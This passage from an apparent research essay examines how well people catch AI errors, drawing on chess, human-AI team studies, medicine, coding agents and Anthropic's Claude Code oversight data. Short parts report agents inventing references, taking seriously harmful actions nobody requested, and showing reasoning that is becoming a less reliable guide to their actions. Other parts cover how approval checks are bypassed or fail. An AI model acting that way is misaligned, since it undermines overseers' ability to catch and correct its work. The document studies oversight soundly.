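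He says such wins have become very hard to find since engines began to use neural networks. In a game from the 2020 world championship final, he planned to force his opponent to advance a pawn three times. The first advance took 37 moves. He believed he could force the next one too, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules allow a player to claim a draw after 50 such moves. The game ended in a draw.

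Edwards won the title with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the 5th championship with a margin of twelve. When Edwards checked his own old games with modern engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them. Neither he nor his opponents had noticed them at the time, so the many wins of earlier decades don't show that people used to catch most mistakes.

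*Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records that the next championship, the 33rd final, lasted from November 2022 to August 2025 and produced 126 draws and 10 wins. All 10 wins went to the remaining opponents of the former champion A. S. Dronov after he died, and those ten players shared the title. The ICCF then could not find 17 qualified players willing to play in the following final and started it with 15.

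No player won a game by outplaying an opponent. The finalists surely differed in skill and diligence, but those differences no longer affected the results. If each game had independently had a 1 in 40 chance of producing a winner, the chance of 126 draws in a row would have been about 4%.

That doesn't prove that the players added nothing. Chess is probably a draw when neither side makes a serious mistake, so two people who caught all their engines' errors would draw. Two people who simply copied their engines' moves would also draw if the engines made no losing errors. Telling these cases apart would require matching correspondence players against the same engines running alone, with the same computers and thinking time. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) surveyed 84 recent chess studies in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* and found that human–AI collaboration remained relatively unexplored.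 They also warned that helping people play better does not show that the team beats the machine.

Chess also has no proper supervisory group to compare with the centaurs. One of the two Hydra machines in the 2005 tournament ran with some human intervention and scored 4 points from 8 games, against 3.5 for the one that ran alone. But the machines had different hardware, and the one with human intervention was using software installed two days before the event. Like other measures of team performance, the scores also reflect everything else that helps a team win, such as preparation and clock management, as well as error detection.

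The chess record weakens one possible argument for the collaborative role, that taking part is enough to keep people useful as machines improve. Edwards had played correspondence chess at a high level since at least 1996 and still analysed his positions in depth, so lost practice is unlikely to explain why he struggled to find wins. The engines had become much better. His difficulty is closer to Bainbridge's "impossible task" of judging a machine that makes better decisions than its supervisor, and the centaurs faced it even though they decided every move.

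Like Bainbridge's argument, this difficulty applies more to errors of quality than to clear breaches of a requirement. The programmer can check a price against the shop's records, but she would face a problem more like the centaurs' if she had to judge whether the AI's design for the whole website would still be easy to change in five years.

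## Studies of writing, coding and medicine with AI

Most experiments on work done with AI score the finished work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. Participants either chose between fixed options, such as labeling a hotel review genuine or fake, or created open-ended content, such as a text.

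| The team compared with | Average difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 better |
| The person or the AI alone, whichever was better | 0.23 worse |
| The same, when choosing between options | 0.27 worse |
| The same, when creating content | 0.19 better |
| The same, when the person alone beat the AI | 0.46 better |
| The same, when the AI alone beat the person | 0.54 worse |

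The difference between choosing tasks and creation tasks seems to favour the collaborative role. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. When the task is to choose between options, this is close to reviewing, whereas creating content usually means sharing the work. However, only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks, and their average gain could easily be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't.

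A good team result also says little about how many of the AI's errors people caught. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same procedure for judging hotel reviews and identifying birds in photographs. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. People alone were right about 55% of the reviews and 81% of the birds, and people who saw the AI's answers were right about 69% and 90%. In 100 cases,

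team's score = AI's score + wrong answers put right − right answers spoiled

To raise the score on the birds from 73 to 90, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors, a hit rate of at least 63%. On the reviews, they spoiled four more answers than they corrected. They could have corrected none of the 27 errors and spoiled 4 correct answers, or corrected all 27 and spoiled 31, so the team's score there is consistent with any hit rate from 0% to 100%.

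Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. This would explain the last two rows of the table. It also fits what happened in chess, where people found it harder to improve on engines as the engines got stronger.

The same researchers have since automated the meta-analysis in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents find the studies and extract the numbers, and the researchers check small samples. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers, all on generative AI. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (by 0.35).

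In these newer studies, AI outperformed people mainly in decision tasks, while the two were about equal at creating content. The earlier difference in results between decision and creation tasks may therefore partly reflect whether the person or the AI was better at the task, rather than the person's role. Teams also did better when the person and the AI handled different sub-tasks. The 2024 analysis could not establish this because only three of its experiments had fixed such a division in advance. The finding is encouraging for collaboration, though not necessarily for error detection, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that studies with divided work may differ from the rest in other ways.

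### Editing an agent's plan or approving its actions

To compare error detection in the two roles, researchers need to plant errors, keep the AI the same and vary what the person does. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) came close to this in *Plan-Then-Execute*. They gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight, and an agent running on GPT-3.5 that wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some checked each action and could correct or replace it, and others did both or neither. Three of the six plans had flaws.

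The clearest test was a currency job with two transactions. The plan put both in one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always left one out. The plans for the alarm and travel jobs were sound, but in the travel job the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

| | Neither | Checked each action | Edited the plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the currency plan correctly | 11% | 20% | 13% | 27% |
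| Currency job succeeded | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarm job succeeded | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Travel job succeeded | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average success over all six jobs | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The first row comes from asking participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Among those who could not edit it, about 15% distrusted a plan that could not work. About 13% of the same people distrusted the three flawless plans. Their sensitivity (d′) was therefore only about 0.1, barely better than guessing. (The other two flawed plans are a poorer test, because the agent often completed those jobs anyway.)

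People who edited the plan were not reliably better at judging it, although a few fixed it. On average, their edits made all three flawless plans worse, and the alarm job failed five times as often when people edited the plan and then left the agent to carry it out.

Checking each action helped only in the travel job, where the agent made its mistake while carrying out the plan. Editing the plan did not help there because the plan was sound. As with the space capsule's diagnostic aid, human involvement seems to help when it covers the stage where the machine goes wrong. But more than three-quarters of the people who checked every action still had a failed trip.

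The very low detection rate on the currency plan probably overstates how bad people are at spotting flawed plans. The plan made sense as ordinary English, but it broke an unusual rule that participants had just learned in a tutorial. Participants were also doing made-up jobs for strangers, and someone moving their own money might check more carefully.

### Having to supply the correction

Reviewers who have to correct the errors they find work a little more like collaborators. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of this requirement with 2,784 people online. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly read from the table. The researchers had chosen the figures. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one. The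 researchers scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

Participants who had to supply the correction objected less often, missing more errors but raising fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, but the lead disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants. In signal detection terms, the extra work mainly made their criterion for objecting stricter.

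Beck and colleagues explain this as people saving themselves effort. It may also be that some reviewers look for the right figure, find that the AI had it, and withdraw their objection. Either way, the repair comes after detection, so it gives the reviewer no extra chance to notice the error. If missed errors do much more harm than false alarms, an employer might do better to let reviewers flag a problem and leave the repair to someone else.

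The kind of error mattered far more than this requirement:

| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented figure | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Figure that broke the definitions participants had received | 31% |

A person can catch a mistyped figure by comparing it with the table, but has to understand the rules to see that a figure in the table is the wrong kind. The same difficulty also caused false alarms. Only 21% of participants accepted a figure that was correct because of a technical distinction between two ways of counting emissions.

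Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts and were more accurate overall, although they also raised more false alarms. Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth nor three wrong figures at the start made a clear difference. An early failure had made Manzey's students more careful, but perhaps many of these participants didn't recognise the early errors and so had no reason to become more suspicious.

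Reviewers can do other kinds of work before they decide. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks. One group first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan. Another had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

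Looking for assumptions was the most effective way to reduce *over-reliance* (accepting wrong AI output). It did not add to participants' mental load, and combining the exercises brought no further benefit. Participants nevertheless thought the what-if exercise was more helpful. The result suggests that supervisors can get better at rejecting bad output without producing any of the work, if their task makes them think about where the output could be wrong. Looking for assumptions may also help with errors that come from shared ones, since a collaborator could do the same exercise.

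### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. On questions that the AI got wrong, people who saw its suggestion made more mistakes than people who worked without it. Among those who saw only the AI's answer, with no explanation, tutors did better than the public but were still wrong on 66% of these questions, compared with 75.5% for the public.

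One possible remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Tool to Teammate* with 70 American doctors and diagnostic cases based on real patients. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, read the AI's analysis and a comparison of it with their own, and then kept or revised their answers.

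| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| Doctor first, after revision | 82% | 688 seconds |
| Doctor first, before seeing the AI | 75% | |
| AI alone | 87% | |

Overall scores did not differ reliably between the two orders, but the doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

This doesn't show that seeing the AI first makes doctors better at catching its errors. The AI was usually right, so doctors could raise their scores by deferring to it, and Everett and colleagues planted no errors that would have lowered the scores of doctors who deferred. The closest thing to evidence of over-reliance is that, in the doctor-first group, scores for diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after the doctor saw the AI's view, though they rose in 52.

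Another weakness of the doctor-first order was that doctors pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the conversations suggested that it didn't. If the AI leans towards the doctor's answer, the two are more likely to make the same mistake, and neither can check the other well. To keep the opinions independent, the system would have to withhold the doctor's answer from the AI as well as the AI's from the doctor.

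*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a tool that listened to a consultation and made suggestions while the doctor was still gathering information. The researchers found signs of over-reliance there too, so even a doctor who is asking the questions can follow the AI too readily.

Collaboration has a more obvious advantage when the person knows something that the AI's output should match. A doctor correcting an AI's draft of her notes can compare it with what she remembers of the consultation. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Without a comparison with reviewers who had not been at the consultation, we can't tell how much of this improvement came from having been there. Omissions were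 particularly hard to spot, just as pilots had trouble noticing when autopilots stopped responding. This is a serious limitation for a reviewer who works mainly from the text.

### Coding assistants and coding agents

Programmers can now choose between tools suited to working alongside AI and tools suited to supervising it. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared GitHub Copilot, which suggests code and answers questions, with OpenHands, an agent that edits files and runs programs by itself. Twenty students who regularly used Copilot spent 40 minutes with each tool on the same type of task, such as fixing a bug in a large program. None had used a coding agent before.

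| | Copilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 25% | 60% |
| Student's own time per correct solution | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Total time, including the agent's work | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

Supervising an agent therefore produced more correct work with less effort. But the study did not measure error detection, and the success rates don't show it, because students who ran out of time count as failures just like students who confidently submitted a wrong solution. Students using Copilot also lost time setting up the software they needed to run their code, which the agent did for them. Since the tools differed both in what they could do and in the role they gave the student, the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

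Chen and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that existing agents had failed to solve alone, yet students working with an agent solved most of them, which suggests that the students caught some errors as supervisors. One student, for example, tried out the agent's work and told it that the new dark mode could not be switched off again. Detecting that error required using the result rather than reading the code. Some of the students' success may just reflect luck, since an agent that fails once may succeed on another attempt.

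Just over half the students said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, although with 20 people this could be chance. One explained that Copilot's "bad code and errors" had helped them understand the changes. Another was surprised that the agent had created ten files with more than 1,000 lines each. Supervisors who understand less of the code are probably less likely to notice a fault that doesn't show up when they run the program. Dissanayake's participants missed many such faults, but none of them used a step-by-step assistant for comparison.

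### Learning to program with AI

People's ability to catch errors after long use of AI depends partly on whether they ever learned how. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to complete two tasks with or without an AI assistant, using Trio, a programming library none of them knew. The assistant could write complete, correct solutions on request. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI on the concepts they had just used.

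Programmers who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked them to find and explain errors in code. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone in the AI group completed the second task, but they did not learn more than the group coding by hand, in which four of the 26 people ran out of time.

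Shen and Tamkin think the participants who coded without AI learned to debug because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. This would also explain why Kessel and Wickens found that practice at controlling a system made people better monitors. But Shen and Tamkin compared using AI with not using it. Any comparison of collaborating with supervising has to come from within the AI group, where screen recordings showed six ways of working.

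| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions and ended by handing over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
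| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

Weighted by group size, the first three groups averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the people who coded by hand. The other three averaged about 33%.

How much people interacted with the AI does not explain the difference. Those in the last group kept going back to the assistant, took the longest and learned the least. They collaborated in that they made decisions between steps, but they left the reasoning to the AI. The two people in the first group let the AI write the code, as the delegators did, but then made sure they understood it. A supervisor can do the same by questioning an agent about its work once it has finished.

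These groups are very small, and participants chose their own way of working. Those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in the subject. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, therefore does not claim in its summary of the study that the ways of working caused the scores. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, and participants knew that the faulty code in it might contain an error, a hint that a programmer reviewing an agent's price calculation in ordinary work does not get.

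### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Bainbridge worried that experienced people would lose a skill they already had. The most direct evidence of this with modern AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots in the camera's video.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system. They looked only at examinations done without AI, in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports their results.

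| | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations that found at least one adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |

At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients, 39 more than they did. The fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

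The fall in detection may still not reflect a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues did not randomly assign doctors or patients, and they had no comparison group of centres that carried on without AI. Detection could have changed with the season or for some other reason unrelated to AI. The patients may also have differed. For example, if doctors began to use the AI mainly for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have fewer, and the detection rate would fall even if the doctors were as skilled as before. A trial that randomly withheld the AI from some doctors for several months, and then tested all of them without it, could show whether using AI reduces skill.

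If the effect is real, it weakens the case for the collaborative role. These doctors worked alongside the AI, steering the camera, examining the bowel and deciding what to remove, while the AI helped only with spotting growths. Their own ability to spot growths would then have declined, as Bainbridge's argument about lost practice predicts. Doctors need that same ability to catch adenomas that the AI misses.

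The fall came within three months, which seems fast for losing a skill built up over years. The doctors might instead have got used to waiting for the AI's marks and searched less actively without them. Such a habit might be easier to reverse than the loss of a skill, but the study doesn't show which of the two happened.

AI may also help people learn to spot abnormalities. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with a detection system later performed better colonoscopies than conventionally trained doctors. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so individual differences could account for the result. But a beginner who sees the AI mark growths she would have missed gets feedback that an expert needs less, so AI could plausibly improve beginners' detection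 skills while weakening experts'. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports a trial designed to examine this and describes the existing evidence as scarce.

### What airline pilots retain

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors or programmers have worked with AI. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the reasoning that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step in the route and recognising that an instrument had failed.

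Recognising a failed instrument is error detection, so this study is more relevant to the question than most studies of lost skill. It suggests that an occasional hour of hand flying may preserve the wrong skill if supervisors most need practice at working out what the aircraft should be doing.

In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who fly and land less often, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did.

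The two results are compatible because Casner and colleagues judged whether pilots could still fly acceptably, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how precisely they flew. Precision can decline long before a pilot can no longer fly acceptably. Neither study followed the same pilots over time, so pilots who fly different routes or use automation differently may have differed to begin with.

Casner and colleagues also asked pilots what they were thinking about while the automation flew. Those whose minds wandered more from the flight tended to do worse at the reasoning tasks. Weak reasoning could have caused the wandering by making the flight harder to follow. But if attention preserves the skill, two pilots could supervise the same autopilot for the same number of years, and only the one who kept working out what it should do next would still notice when it did something else.

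## How people oversee AI agents in practice

Someone who gives a job to an AI agent can intervene while the agent works. Suppose the programmer asks an agent to build her comparison page. The agent reads the shop's existing code and may write a plan for her to approve. It then works in a loop, choosing an action, such as editing a file or running a test, carrying it out and reading the result. The loop ends when the agent finishes or stops to ask a question, or when she interrupts it. She can also arrange *checkpoints*, planned stops at which she inspects the work before the agent continues.

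| Where the person enters | What she does | Her role |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing a plan | Edits the steps, or accepts or rejects them as they stand | Collaborative if she edits, supervisory if she only says yes or no |
| Approving actions | Allows or refuses each action before the agent takes it | Supervisory, although she is present at every step |
| Answering questions | Makes a decision that the agent has passed to her | Weakly collaborative |
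| Interrupting | Stops the agent while it works | Supervisory, unless she then does some of the work or decides what comes next |
| Checkpoint | Inspects the work so far | Supervisory if she only looks for faults, collaborative if she also decides what comes next |
| Reviewing the result | Accepts the finished work or sends it back | Supervisory |

She may do all of these in one run, so her role can change several times in an hour.

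Whether the person or the agent starts the exchange also matters. Feng and colleagues, whose scale of agent autonomy includes both roles, imagine an agent that can't read an article behind a paywall and tells the user, who decides that it can skip the article. They also imagine an agent that invents references. The user can take over the search, but she has to notice the invented references herself. An agent's questions can therefore bring her back only for problems that the agent has recognised, not for silent failures.

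Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Approving every action seems safest because the person sees each step before it happens, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a drawback, *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

### What users of Claude Code do

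Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines millions of interactions between people and agents. Some come from Claude Code, and others from the interface other companies use to build agents on Anthropic's models. For the second group, the researchers could see individual actions but not whole sessions.

The study divides Claude Code sessions into *turns*. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

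| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needed no manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets these figures as evidence that users change how they oversee agents as they gain experience. New users approve actions one at a time and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users still oversee the agent by actively monitoring it, perhaps with a better sense of when to intervene. Anthropic concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer.

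The Decoder, a technology news site, however, reported from the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but from a low base. If sessions with and without manual approval contain similar numbers of turns, experienced users let about 20 more turns in every 100 go without any approval and interrupt about 4 more.

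Some of the increase in interruptions may have nothing to do with better monitoring. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Its default settings also pushed new users towards approving actions, so some of the change in approvals may just come from people adjusting their settings.

The experienced users may also have been different from the start. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have trusted it more in their first week than people who tried it and left. Researchers would need to follow the same users over time to separate the effect of experience from this selection.

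Interruptions are also an imperfect measure of error detection because users interrupt for other reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% were because the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. Other users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about what they needed. If the 32% applies to new and experienced users alike, new users interrupted to give context or corrections in about 1.6% of turns, and experienced users in about 2.9%. Some of these users were adding information and hadn't noticed a mistake.

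### When the agent asks

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to collect test results or other diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for a password or other access (12%) and get approval before acting (11%).

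When an agent asks the user to choose between approaches, the user collaborates in the work to a small degree. The programmer who decides whether the page should store prices or look them up each time learns something about how it works, which could help her notice a wrong price later. She learns almost nothing about the work from supplying a password, so the number of questions the agent asks is a poor measure of how involved she is. Anthropic also cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop when it should.

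In the data from other companies' agents, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every action becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and experienced users may give agents more of the complex tasks. Both percentages are probably too high, because the Claude model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none.

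This pattern is worrying if complex work contains more errors, as seems likely. But someone who checks the 67% of actions most likely to contain errors could catch more of them than someone who glances at 87%, so these figures also don't show how many errors people miss.

### Interruptions without a count of errors

Anthropic did not measure how many errors users missed, so a rising interruption rate is compatible with better or worse error detection, even if users interrupt only when the agent has made a real error.

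| | New users | Experienced users, same tasks | Experienced users, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with an error, per 100 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Interruptions per 100 turns | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Hit rate | 50% | 90% | 30% |

Experienced users interrupt almost twice as often as new users. This could mean that they have become much better at catching errors, if their tasks are the same, or that they now catch a smaller share of errors, if their tasks are harder. Records of Tesla disengagements are ambiguous in the same way.

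Anthropic also reports that, among its own employees, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic takes this as a good sign too, since people got better results with less intervention. That may well be right, as a more capable agent gives people less to correct. But if more interruptions suggest active monitoring and fewer suggest a better agent, we can't tell from the number of interruptions whether the monitoring works.

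Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish perceived oversight (how careful people feel), behavioural oversight (what they do) and effective oversight (whether they catch errors). Approvals and interruptions show only behavioural oversight, and users who don't realise they are checking carelessly have no reason to interrupt. In a preliminary study with 12 people, they found that users had accepted plausible results without evaluating them thoroughly and recognised this only in retrospect.

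### Dangerous commands among the approvals

A later experiment, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), did plant errors. In it, 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. The researchers also gave the same commands to *auto mode*, an automated check that determines which actions an agent may take without asking.

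| Who checked | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 (13.6%) |
| Automated check | 937 (89%) |
| At least one of the two | 943 (89.6%) |

The last row, calculated from the overlap that Anthropic reports, shows that the testers would have added little to the automated check. The check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped only 6 of those, or 5%. They would have stopped about 16 if their misses had been independent of the check's. The commands that the check missed therefore seem to have been hard for people to recognise as well.

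Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check's rate stayed the same, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but testers who click through requests without reading them may also be more likely than careful testers to reach their fiftieth request.

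Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, though, because even early in a session the testers approved 83% of the dangerous commands. They had less reason to worry than a programmer on her own computer, since the projects weren't theirs and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a programmer would notice a command that deletes her files. Anthropic also designed the test and sells the product that performed better in it.

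The experiment gives no false alarm rate, but in ordinary use people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission requests. If the testers rejected harmless requests at the same rate, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.8, well below Anna's or Boris's in the earlier example.

Users respond quite differently to plans than to permission requests. They reject 39% of plans, so they evidently don't just agree to whatever an agent puts in front of them. A plan is a single document about the purpose of the work, whereas a permission request may be one of hundreds of technical commands. However, a rejection isn't necessarily a detected error. The user may prefer another approach, and the people who judged an agent's plans in the experiment by He and colleagues could barely tell flawed plans from sound ones.

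The product was originally designed for users to approve every action, but many had stopped doing so before auto mode became the default in August 2026. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed. Almost half of the command-line version's active users had written rules allowing certain commands to run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything.

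People receive far fewer approval requests under auto mode. If the automated check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user directly. Manual approvals return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. People may pay more attention to requests when they are rare, but they might also rely on the automated check instead of thinking about the request themselves. Anthropic's experiment tested neither possibility, because its testers all faced a long series of ordinary requests.

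Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. For example, users might keep manual approval on for riskier tasks.

### Reading what the agent did

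A person who lets the agent run can read its *trace*, a record of its actions and reasoning. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of traces from an agent that operates a computer. Participants shown a long display of steps and summaries missed small errors that greatly affected the result. A new design reduced the time people spent finding errors, but that doesn't by itself mean they found more errors.

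The studies also found two problems that better presentation may not solve. Agents build assumptions into their work, and users' ideas of what counts as correct are subjective and can change. The programmer might not decide whether "price" should include delivery until she sees the finished page. If she then decides that it should, she would call leaving it out an error, even though the agent's work fit her original description.

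A trace may also omit what she most needs to know. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that agents' visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they do.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise an agent while it runs because reviewing its output can't reliably catch its errors. The argument is strongest for actions that nobody can undo, where a review at the end comes too late. For other errors, it depends on people noticing more during the run than afterwards. The testers who approved dangerous commands were supervising during the run, so being present is not enough if the person sees a stream of commands with no reason to examine any one of them.

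There is still little direct evidence from normal work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes research on human oversight of AI as mostly conceptual arguments and controlled studies with artificial checking tasks.

### How much agents can do alone

Reviewing an agent's work becomes harder as the work gets longer. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the longest time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. It was about an hour in March 2025. They estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

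A 27-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the agent may finish them much faster. It doesn't mean that the agent can do everything a person does in 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that the human times are for someone new to the project.

The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time hardly changed under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For the newest figure, that would mean a range of about 12 to 62 hours.

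Agents do less well on everyday research. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on the company's own researchers, OpenAI estimated how often agents complete the tasks given to them without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time the task would take a person | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
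|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the increase since March can't be attributed to capability alone.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that there is a large gap between how AI agents perform on benchmarks and in real work. He calculates that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time in real research is 33 times shorter than an estimate for the same models based on METR's measurements. Benchmark tasks need clear instructions and a result that someone can score, while real tasks are often messier. One objection he discusses is that some tasks in the real data may have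 been impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are.

For someone overseeing an agent, the lower success rates matter more than the longest time horizon. A person who hands over a day's work can expect to find something wrong or unfinished more often than not, so she has good reason to check it. That reason weakens as agents improve. The share of 4-to-8-hour tasks that agents failed to complete unaided fell from 87% to 65% in seven months, and people tend to check machines less when they are reliable.

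People also still contribute to many of the successes. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, over the six months before September, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI wrote in the September edition of *Research acceleration* (2026) that its researchers often run several agent sessions at once. A researcher running four agents can give each one, on average, at most a quarter of her attention.

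Some companies rely on a single review long after the work begins. At the self-driving company Nuro, according to Anthropic, agents work overnight and return finished changes for people to review in the morning. An agent that misunderstands its task early in the night could build on the mistake until then.

### Two hundred steps

An invented example shows what the timing of a review can change. An agent takes 200 steps to build the comparison page and has a 1% chance of making an error at each step. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

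1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87%, and the average number of errors is 2. An agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right will therefore rarely complete the whole job without an error.

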